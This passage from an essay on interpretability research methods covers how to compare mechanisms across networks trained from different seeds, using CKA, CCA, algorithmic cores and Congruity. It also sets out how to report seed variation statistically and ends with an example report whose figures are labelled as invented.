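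Comparing circuits connection by connection runs into the same problem, since attention heads have no fixed order either. Connections can be a poor guide even within one network, where the numbering is fixed. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence, so after A B C D … A B C the model should output D. The researchers varied the inputs, not the training seed, drawing the words from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of all four. They ran the search three times for each of these five conditions, with fresh examples each time.

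The overlap between two circuits is the number of connections they share, divided by the number that appear in either. In the largest model, circuits from different conditions had an average overlap of 0.366, hardly lower than the 0.385 for repeated searches within one condition. The low overlap between conditions therefore doesn't show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

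The circuits agreed much better when the researchers compared their function instead of their individual connections. The researchers started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those found in only one condition, and measured the gain in accuracy. In the largest model, the gain was 0.756 on the condition where they had found the added connections and 0.733 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other conditions was 81 to 97% of the gain on the original one, so circuits with different connections can be nearly interchangeable.

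This test rearranges connections within one network. It has no direct equivalent for networks trained from different seeds, because a connection in one network has no fixed counterpart in the other. Researchers first need a way to compare the networks' internal vectors.

### Similarity measures that ignore rotation

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a common measure of this kind. Researchers run both networks on the same inputs and record the vectors at one layer of each. Let X and Y be the two resulting tables, with one row per input and each column shifted so that its average is zero. In its linear form, the measure is

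CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The result is 1 if one table is a rotated and rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no column of one correlates with any column of the other. Reordering the neurons or rotating the embedding space makes no difference, and the two networks can have different widths.

CKA still depends on which features a network uses. If two Clocks add modulo 59 with three equally strong circles each, the CKA of their embeddings is the share of frequencies they have in common, because waves with different frequencies are uncorrelated over the 59 numbers. The same holds for their logits. The table shows this case and three others, calculated from the formulas for ideal networks. The lookup table in the last row has a separate slot for each number and stores the logits that the Clock would give.

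| Pair of networks | CKA of embeddings | CKA of logits | Same procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Clocks, no shared frequency | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Two Clocks, one shared frequency | 0.33 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Clock and Pizza, same three frequencies | 1 | 0.81 | Disputed |
| Clock and lookup table | 0.32 | 1 | No |

Two Clocks with different frequencies answer every sum correctly by the same steps, yet their similarity is zero. The lookup table, which does no addition, is more similar to the first Clock than the second Clock is, at both ends of the network. Relabelling the inputs can turn one frequency into another, but the same relabelling has to work for all three of a Clock's frequencies. Only 29 of the 3,654 possible sets of three frequencies can be matched to a given set by relabelling.

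CKA also gives the most weight to the directions along which the vectors vary most. A direction with 1% of the variance barely affects the score, even if the network depends on that direction to get some answers right.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) avoids this weighting. It finds the pair of directions, one in each network, whose values correlate most strongly, then finds a second pair, and so on. Stretching or rotating either network's activations doesn't change the result, so a direction along which the activations vary little counts as much as one along which they vary a lot. Its drawback is that it can find agreement in directions that neither network uses.

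### Extracting and comparing algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, tries to solve this by first finding the part of each network's vectors that the task depends on. An algorithmic core is a small set of directions that is both sufficient and necessary for the task. The method has four steps:

1. Record the vectors at one layer for many inputs, and calculate how much each output would respond to a small change in each value.
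2. Find the directions along which the vectors vary a lot and which also affect the outputs strongly. (If H holds the centred vectors and J the responses, these directions come from the leading singular vectors of HJᵀ.)
3. Keep only these directions, then remove only these directions. They are sufficient if the network still performs the task in the first case, and necessary if its performance falls to about chance in the second.
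4. Fit a matrix that predicts how the position within the core changes from one step to the next, and compare its eigenvalues across networks.

Eigenvalues describe how a matrix stretches, shrinks and rotates vectors. They do not depend on the choice of coordinates, so two cores can have the same eigenvalues even if they lie in quite different directions.

Schiffman first tried this on a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each symbol depends only on the one before. The chain had four symbols, and at each step it repeated the current symbol with probability 0.75 or moved to the next with probability 0.25. Three one-layer transformers, trained from different seeds, learned to predict the sequence. Each network's vectors had 64 values, and each core had three dimensions.

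| | Accuracy, intact | Core only | Core removed | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.261 | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.51 |
| Network 2 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.237 | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.49 |
| Network 3 | 0.748 | 0.748 | 0.247 | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.48 |
| The chain itself | 0.75 at best | | 0.25 by chance | 0.75 ± 0.25i, 0.50 |

The overlap between the directions of two cores was about 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical. Random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.047, on average, so a direct comparison shows no more overlap than chance. The canonical correlations between the same cores were 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96.

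Controls on twelve networks show how easily such correlations arise. For untrained networks, the three correlations were 0.90, 0.79 and 0.45, averaging 0.71. Only the third clearly separated them from trained networks, for which it was 0.95. Schiffman also used CCA to find the three directions that agreed best between trained networks, without first looking for cores. These directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task.

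The matching eigenvalues are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because the task nearly guarantees them. Suppose a network stored only the current symbol, as one of four points that do not all lie in a plane. The sequence moves between symbols with the chain's probabilities, so the best linear prediction of the next point from the current one has the chain's eigenvalues, wherever the four points lie. Any accurate network has to represent the current symbol. The result shows that all the networks store it in a compact form, but they could have obtained it in different ways.

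Schiffman trained three two-layer transformers on addition modulo 53. Once they could answer new sums, each had a core that was sufficient and necessary. To find out what the cores compute, he averaged each core's position over all sums with the same answer, then fitted a matrix that moves each average to the one for the next answer up. In all three networks the matrix's eigenvalues lay on the unit circle, so it rotates without stretching or shrinking. The networks used different rotations, as other networks differ in their frequencies.

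This comparison shows agreement between networks that use different frequencies, where CKA would not. But it can't tell a Clock from a Pizza. Their logits differ only in how they depend on a − b, and averaging over all sums with the same answer removes that dependence, so both would give perfect rotations.

The result also depends on when training stops. When Schiffman switched off weight decay soon after the networks had learned to generalise, the cores stayed small. With continued weight decay, they grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50, and the number of rotations approached the maximum of 26. Networks that use nearly all the available rotations must share most of them. The rotations also become less informative, because 26 equally strong circles place all 53 answers at the same distance from one another, as would a network that gave each answer its own direction.

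The most demanding comparison used six language models of different sizes from four families. The models had to supply the name that is not repeated, a task Miller and colleagues studied in GPT-2. Schiffman found one core at the repeated name and another at the last word, and fitted a matrix that predicts how the second responds to a change in the first. Within one model, the matrix explained 77% of the response on average. A matrix from a different model, translated by matching the two models' vectors on natural text, explained 60%. When the matching was shuffled, it explained 0%. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than correlated vectors alone, because the translated matrix predicts the effect of an intervention in one network from a relationship found in another.

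### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, ask whether two networks share an interpretation when nobody knows what the interpretation is. In their definition, two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all such networks, so their algorithm, Congruity, works with samples:

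1. Make variants of each network by changing it in ways that should preserve its interpretation, such as altering components the task does not depend on.
2. Check whether a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the second. "Closer" means that a linear map can convert one network's vectors into the other's with less error.
3. Do the same starting from the second network.
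4. Repeat many times, and record how often each network is closer to its own kind. Call these two rates p₁ and p₂.

Congruity = 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|

If the two networks share an interpretation, each comparison should be equally likely to go either way, so both rates are 0.5 and Congruity is 1. If each network is always closer to its own variants, both rates are 1 and Congruity is 0.

To test the measure, Sun and Toneva needed networks whose mechanisms they knew. They chose the task of deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and wrote six programs for it. Two look for duplicates without sorting the list. The other four sort it first. One of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate, and another checks whether the gaps between neighbours are all equal.

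They translated each program into a transformer, then trained 100 new networks to reproduce its intermediate steps as well as its answers. The networks had between two and six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could not show which program a network followed.

Networks built from the same program had high Congruity. Average Congruity was 0.01 between sorting and duplicate-finding programs, and 0.43 within the group of sorting programs. If the 0.43 includes each program's comparison with itself, which is close to 1, different sorting programs average only about 0.24.

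Sun and Toneva describe the measure as well calibrated, but they report no false-positive or false-negative rates. The measure separates the two broad groups on average, but the averages aren't enough to tell how often it would misclassify a single pair, or where to put the cut-off between "same" and "different" for two programs that share a sorting step.

The formula can also give a congruity of 1 when the two networks' variants are easy to tell apart. Suppose the variants of one network are almost identical, while those of the other are scattered widely around them. The first network is always closer to its own variants, so p₁ = 1. The second may always be closer to the first network than to its own variants, so p₂ = 0. Congruity is then 1, but reporting both rates would reveal the difference.

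Networks from ordinary training, for which no program exists, pose a further problem. If we alter only the unused parts of a Clock, all its variants keep the same frequencies. They will be closer to each other than to a Clock with other frequencies, so Congruity will be near 0 even though the two networks add in the same way. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that how researchers make the variants determines the level at which they compare interpretations.

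On the name-completion task, Congruity averaged 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. This pattern is expected, since earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. But the families also differ in design and training data, and either difference could make their vectors less alike. None of these comparisons changed only the seed.

### What a consistency score has to tell apart

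Sun and Toneva prove that any two networks with identical outputs count as equivalent if we are free to choose the level of description, so a measure can always produce agreement by ignoring enough detail. One way to see this is to describe each network as a single step from input to output. Another is to build a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs. Each original network is then a valid simplified description of the larger one, even if their internal computations have nothing in common.

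Less extreme versions occur in practice. Bayat Makou and colleagues took the connections common to all five conditions and tested them in two ways. Keeping only those connections gave accuracies between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model. Keeping every outgoing connection of any component that had at least one of them gave 0.51 to 0.99. In the largest model, the two accuracies differed by 0.85, so the second, coarser test would have passed a set of connections that could barely do the task.

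A consistency score needs both positive and negative controls. For a positive control, researchers can compare a network with a copy whose neurons they have reordered and whose vectors they have rotated. A score designed to be unaffected by those changes should be at its maximum. A harder positive control uses two networks built from the same program.

Random directions and untrained networks are useful negative controls, but a measure could separate them from trained networks merely by detecting that the trained ones have learned the task. A better control is a network that solves the task equally well in another way. The Markov-chain and modular-addition experiments with cores lack one. A hand-built Clock network and a hand-built Pizza network with the same frequencies would be suitable, and the eigenvalue comparison would fail to separate them.

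Bayat Makou and colleagues did include a control of this kind. They trained small transformers on a task with two cues, one for copying from the prompt and one for ignoring the prompt and giving a memorised answer. In six of the networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the researchers' method detected the difference. This makes their finding that rare and common words share a mechanism more credible.

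The sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues would make a good test of whether a measure detects differences caused by the seed alone. Ablation splits their 100 baseline networks into groups of 74 and 26 without using a similarity score. This gives 3,026 pairs within a group and 1,924 pairs across groups. A measure that always indicated agreement would be correct for about 61% of all pairs, despite being wrong for every pair across groups.

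## How should variation across seeds be reported?

Mechanistic interpretability has no accepted standard for reporting results from several trained networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists cherry-picked examples and poor reproducibility among the field's problems, and calls for established reporting practices. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, make the same case with the permutation networks, on which two peer-reviewed studies contradicted each other until a third reconciled them. As a precedent, they cite biology's short list of minimum requirements for reporting gene-activity experiments. But they don't offer a finished standard, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour.

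The procedure below combines published advice with ordinary statistics:

1. State which networks the claim covers: their design, their hyperparameters and what the seed changes.
2. Count the runs trained, discarded and analysed.
3. Fix the scores and cut-offs on one set of networks, then test them on held-out networks.
4. Vary the seed alone before varying any hyperparameter.
5. Show every network's score.
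6. Report the results for each solution class.
7. Describe the networks on which the explanation failed.

### Defining the population and counting the runs

A good example of the first two steps comes from outside interpretability, in a comparison of methods for predicting numbers when some values are rare in the data. *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation* (2026) lists its ten seeds (42 to 51) and everything they control, including the data split, the starting weights, the order of the examples and dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). It also gives the total number of runs, 630 (9 datasets × 7 methods × 10 seeds).

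Descriptions of seed variation need careful wording because a seed can change more than the usual description suggests. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine new versions of Pythia at each of five sizes, for a total of ten per size with the originals. They write that the seed changes the "batch composition", rather than using the more common phrase "data order". Their software shuffles whole documents and then packs them into fixed-length sequences, so each seed produces different sequences, not the same ones in a new order.

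The description should include the hyperparameters because a result may not hold with different ones. All the sorting networks of width 32 were two-stage and none of width 80 were, so a count at one width would not have held at the other.

Discarded runs matter because they may differ from the rest. *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018) usually evaluated eight seeds but, according to a footnote, left out any that did not finish, in the belief that this did not affect the conclusions. That may be true, but readers cannot check because the footnote does not give the number of missing runs.

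If readers knew how many runs were discarded, they could at least work out limits on how often an explanation holds. Suppose a researcher trains 60 networks, discards 10 and finds that an explanation holds for 30 of the other 50. The explanation holds for 60% of the networks analysed, but it could hold for between 50% and 67% of those trained, depending on the ten discarded runs. The range is much wider when a filter removes most networks, as when Zhong and colleagues kept only the 34.31% of single-layer networks with circular embeddings. Filtering is legitimate, but the filter becomes part of the definition of the population.

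### Testing scores on held-out networks

Lan and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on kinds of input that were not used to develop it. The same reasoning supports testing it on held-out networks too, although this is not yet an established practice.

A score can easily appear to work on the networks that inspired it. With one Clock and one Pizza, any score that gives them different values separates them perfectly. More generally, suppose a score is meaningless and ranks the networks at random. With n networks of each kind, the probability that some cut-off separates the two kinds perfectly, in either direction, is

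2 · (n!)² / (2n)!

The chance that a meaningless score perfectly separates Clocks from Pizzas, whichever kind scores higher, is 100% with one network of each kind, 33% with two, 10% with three and 0.8% with five. A researcher who tried twenty meaningless scores on three Clocks and three Pizzas would find, on average, two that separated the two kinds perfectly.

Researchers can randomly split the networks into a design set and a held-out set before examining any of them. They use the design set to choose the score, the cut-off and the ablation method, then apply all three unchanged to the held-out set and count the errors against labels obtained by another method. If they adjust the cut-off after seeing the held-out results, the held-out networks become part of the design set, and they need to train new networks for another test.

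### Varying the seed before the settings

To separate the effect of the seed from that of the hyperparameters, researchers should first train a batch of networks with identical settings. Gatmiry and colleagues also fixed the order of the training data, so that only the starting weights varied. Researchers can then vary the data split or the batch order, and after that the hyperparameters, with several seeds at each setting. Reusing the same seed numbers at each width does not hold the starting weights constant because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another.

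*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) advises randomising as many sources of variation as possible, because the starting weights contributed much less to the variance of its benchmark results than the choice of training and test data did. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) considers it risky to rely on a single fixed seed, or to vary only the seed when comparing the performance of different methods. More than half of the 85 language-processing articles it analysed did at least one of these.

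A researcher testing whether one training method beats another should include every source of variation, because leaving one out makes the result look more certain than it is. Measuring the effect of the seed, however, requires holding the other sources fixed. *We need to talk about random seeds* classifies this use, called sensitivity analysis, as safe. But if the claim extends to networks with other data splits or widths, the researcher has to vary those too.

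### How many networks to train

Suppose that a fraction q of the networks in a population use a different algorithm. The chance that a sample of n networks contains none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If all n networks agree, the largest q that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this chance 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n for large samples

| Networks, all in agreement | Share that could still differ |
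|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If all ten networks in a sample use the same algorithm, up to about a quarter of the population could still work differently, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% requires 59 networks that all agree. The right number depends on how rare an exception would have to be before it stopped mattering. A single clear exception is enough to refute the claim that all networks use one algorithm.

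When only some of the networks pass a test, the observed share needs an interval. If a fraction p of n networks pass, the Wilson interval, which works reasonably well for small samples, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95%

If 45 of 100 networks pass, the 95% confidence interval is about 36 to 55%, so we cannot tell whether the explanation holds for a minority or a slight majority. The interval is about 26 to 66% if 9 of 20 pass, and 40 to 50% if 180 of 400 pass.

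These calculations assume that the networks are independent draws from one population. If a researcher trains 59 networks spread over five widths and they all agree, the 5% limit applies to that mixture of widths. For each width, with only about twelve networks, the limit is about 22%.

### Showing every network

If an explanation scores 100% on six networks and 0% on four, its average score is 60%, which is not close to its score on any network. Readers can see from the standard deviation, 52 points, that the scores vary a lot, but not that they fall into two groups.

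Medians can hide even more. Van der Wal and colleagues summarise their benchmark results by the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the values), and look for outliers more than two standard deviations from the mean. This suited their language models, whose accuracies were mostly close together. The two outliers they found, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model size, both had loss spikes during training. But if eight of ten networks scored 100% and two scored 0%, the median and both quartiles would be 100%. The mean would be 80% and the standard deviation at least 40 points, so the two failures would be within two standard deviations of the mean and would not count as outliers.

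A plot with one point per network can show whether the scores fall into separate groups. Gatmiry and colleagues plotted a curve for every seed and, beside the curves, a histogram of the scores after ablation, so the two groups of sorting networks are easy to see. With larger samples, a formal test such as Hartigan's dip test can help. It measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. Zhao and colleagues applied it to the losses of their 80 partly reset Qwen2.5 models and found that a distribution with a single peak would be very unlikely to produce so large a departure (p < 0.001).

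Very different sets of scores can have similar means and standard deviations across seeds. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits, changing only the seed. For 100 images, they then tried to prove that no change to the pixels below a certain size could alter the network's answer. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, partly because training stopped once a network reached 99.4%. But at one size of change, the share of images with a proof averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100% would give about the same standard deviation, and so would five networks near 25% and five near 83%.

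Le and Cao also surveyed eleven papers that claimed to improve this kind of robustness. None reported a confidence interval, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. The variation among Le and Cao's ten networks shows why a comparison between single training runs is hard to trust. It doesn't show that any of the eleven papers' improvements was due to chance, since those papers used other networks and methods.

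### Reporting each solution class

If the scores form groups, the share of networks in each group and the typical score within it are more useful than the overall average. For ordinary addition, Zhao and colleagues reported the share of runs that got at least 20% of the 40-digit sums right and, separately, the average accuracy of those runs. Both numbers rose fairly gradually with network size, except for a jump between two and three layers, while the most common result across seeds rose sharply at a particular size. Someone who trained one network per size would probably have seen that sharp rise and concluded that the ability requires a network of that size.

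The choice of seed can also change the conclusion. On the counting task, Zhao and colleagues picked out the seed whose accuracy rose most abruptly with model size and the one whose accuracy rose most steadily. Both used the same training data and hyperparameters, but each alone would support a different account of how model size affects the skill.

The classes should come from a measurement other than the result they are meant to explain. Gatmiry and colleagues classified their sorting networks by ablation at the training length, then compared them on longer lists. Classifying them by accuracy on longer lists would have guaranteed a difference there. If the scores form a continuum, as in the task of making change, reporting the continuum is better than imposing a cut-off.

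Lan and colleagues advise reporting negative cases, and naming the seeds helps others examine them. A description of what went wrong is more useful than a failure rate. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave a strong guarantee for only 45% of their S5 networks, but they identified two specific faults in the networks where it failed, which other researchers can use as a starting point.

### Why repeated analysis cannot replace repeated training

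Anani and colleagues repeated their certified circuit search 40 times with different random seeds for each of 100 image categories. On average, two circuits for the same category shared 97.3% of their combined components, and the overlap stayed above 95% even for the ten least stable categories. This is strong evidence that the search is repeatable, but it doesn't show whether another training run would produce the same circuits.

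To see how much this matters, suppose that each score is the population's average plus two independent deviations: one for the network, with standard deviation σ_net, and one for the analysis, with standard deviation σ_an. If a researcher trains N networks and analyses each one r times, the standard error of the average score is

√(σ_net²/N + σ_an²/(N·r))

Increasing r shrinks only the second term. The table shows three ways to spend 50 analyses when both standard deviations are 10 points.

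| Networks | Analyses of each | Standard error for the population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 1 | 2.0 points |

In the first row, the 50 scores give a standard error of 10/√50 = 1.4 points. That is correct for the average of this one network, but about seven times too small for the population average. The researcher cannot discover the error from the data, because σ_net cannot be estimated from one network. Someone who treated the 50 scores in the second row as independent would make a similar mistake, reporting a standard error of about 2.0 points instead of 3.5.

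If training cost nothing, a new network for every analysis would always be best. When it does cost something, the most efficient number of analyses per network is

r = (σ_an/σ_net) · √(cost of training / cost of one analysis)

If training a network costs 25 times as much as analysing it and the two standard deviations are equal, each network deserves five analyses.

The choice of test examples also adds error. Researchers usually score all the networks on the same examples, so if those happen to be easy, every network looks good, and training more networks does not help. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Multi-Bootstrap to account for this, along with 25 versions of the language model BERT. The researcher draws a new set of networks at random from the existing ones, allowing repeats, does the same with the test examples, and recalculates the average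 score. After many repetitions, the spread of the averages reflects both sources of uncertainty. To measure the effect of a change to the networks, the researcher can draw each original together with its altered version, which removes much of the variation between seeds from the comparison.

The method can't reveal a solution class that is missing from the sample. If all ten networks score 100% on every example, every redrawn set does too, so the interval has zero width even though the 26% limit still applies.

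### Deciding what "the same mechanism" means

Counting the networks that share a mechanism requires a decision about what they have to share. Trott proposes five respects in which a mechanism found in one language model might recur in another:

| Respect | Example of a claim |
|---|---|
| Functional | Some attention head in every network does this job |
| Positional | The head is always about halfway through the layers |
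| Developmental | The head appears after about two billion words and word fragments of training |
| Relational | The head always sits one layer after another specific kind of head |
| Configurational | The head's weights always lie in a particular region of the space of possible weights |

He regards the functional claim as the minimum, since two components that do different jobs are hardly the same mechanism. The other claims add detail, and each can fail separately. If a researcher writes only that a head "was found in all seeds", readers have to guess which of these claims the researcher means.

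In Trott's own test, on heads that attend to the immediately preceding word or fragment, timing agreed better across seeds than position did. He plotted each network's strongest such attention against training time, and the curves for different seeds of the same model size had an average correlation of 0.99. The correlation between models of different sizes was 0.95. This suggests that the measure is not very demanding, because any two curves that stay flat and then rise at about the same point will correlate strongly. In the smallest model, the heads formed in the third layer with some seeds and in the fourth with others. Trott did not test the functional claim, because he identified the heads by where they attend and did not ablate them to see what they contribute.

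*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) cites a similar result, in which the heads that help a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word appear in different layers across seeds. It argues that researchers should confirm a proposed link between a mechanism and a behaviour in several training settings before relying on it.

### Large models and claims about one network

An obvious objection is that large language models are rarely trained from several seeds. A single BERT run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips in 2021, and much larger models cost far more to train. Van der Wal and colleagues limited their study to models of up to 410 million weights because of the cost.

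Trott accepts that the problem is real and adds that the models available to researchers are not a representative sample of possible models. But he argues that testing a generalisation is no less important when it is difficult. Some suites with several seeds exist, including Pythia, and not every study needs everything they offer. For example, a study of where heads form doesn't need copies of the network saved during training. He thinks institutions will eventually have to coordinate to train more such suites.

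The reply is sound, but it does not help someone who has one large model and wants to generalise from it today. Results from small Pythia models may not transfer to large ones. Zhao and colleagues reset a few layers of a large model and then trained the whole model further. This takes less compute than training from scratch, but all 80 of their networks began with most of their weights from the same original. They therefore sample the possible continuations of one model, which are likely to vary less than models trained from scratch.

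Researchers can always narrow their claims. Sellam and colleagues distinguish claims about an artifact, meaning one particular trained network, from claims about the procedure that produced it. One network is enough to support a claim about that network, such as why a deployed model gives a certain answer. It is also enough to show that something is possible, such as that a transformer with ordinary attention can learn a Pizza algorithm. It is not enough to support a general claim about how transformers add, because another training run may give a different result. The original BERT, for example, did better than all 25 of its re-trained versions on one benchmark and worse on another, though small differences in the training set-up may be partly responsible.

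Repeating the analysis is the right check for a claim about one network. Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled sets of examples and reporting how much the results overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum average overlap of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Their own circuits had an overlap of only 0.56, so many published circuits might also fall short. Rewording the prompts gave an overlap of 0.80.

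Choosing the network that scores best among several makes its score overstate how it will do on new images, even if the claim is only about that network. Le and Cao object to training ten networks and deploying the most robust, which might seem justified because each proof applies to a specific network. They argue that this treats the seed as one more setting to tune on the test data. The proofs remain valid for the images they cover, but the score is biased. If ten equally good networks each had an independent measurement error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the best would appear about 7.7 points better than it is. Scoring the chosen network again on fresh images removes this bias.

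### A model report

The example below is an imaginary experiment at the boundary between Clocks and Pizzas. Every figure is invented except the modulus and the number of possible sums. The score is the share of the variance in the correct logits that a − b explains. The independent check is circle isolation, which should make a Pizza's accuracy collapse at particular values of a − b.

| Item | Report (invented figures) |
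|---|---|
| Population | One-layer transformers that add modulo 59, with width 128 and attention rate 0.5. They reach 100% accuracy and have circular embeddings. |
| What the seed changes | The starting weights only. All networks have the same training sums, and every step uses all of them. |
| Design set | Seeds 1–60: 60 trained, 3 discarded for accuracy, 37 without circular embeddings, 20 analysed. |
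| Held-out set | Seeds 61–240: 180 trained, 9 discarded for accuracy, 111 without circular embeddings, 60 analysed. |
| Cut-offs, fixed on the design set | Pizza pattern: at least 70% of the variance explained. No Pizza pattern: at most 30%. Anything between is unclassified. |
| Held-out results | Pizza pattern: 33 of 60 (55%, interval 42–67%). No Pizza pattern: 21 (35%, interval 24–48%). Unclassified: 6 (10%, interval 5–20%). A plot shows all 60 scores. |
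| Independent check | Accuracy collapsed as predicted in all 33 networks with the pattern, so up to 9% of such networks could still be exceptions. It did not collapse in 19 of the 21 without the pattern (90%, interval 71–97%). |
| Failures | Seeds 97 and 203 had no Pizza pattern, but their accuracy collapsed. Both have strong waves at doubled frequencies. Deleting these restored the pattern in seed 97 but not in seed 203, which remains unexplained. |
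| Repeat analyses | None needed for the score, which uses all 3,481 sums and gives the same value every time. |
| Claim | With these settings, changing the starting weights alone can change whether a network shows the Pizza pattern. |
| Limits | The percentages apply only to networks with circular embeddings. Among all 171 accurate held-out networks, the share with the Pizza pattern could be anywhere from 19 to 84%, before allowing for sampling error. Other widths and attention rates remain untested. |
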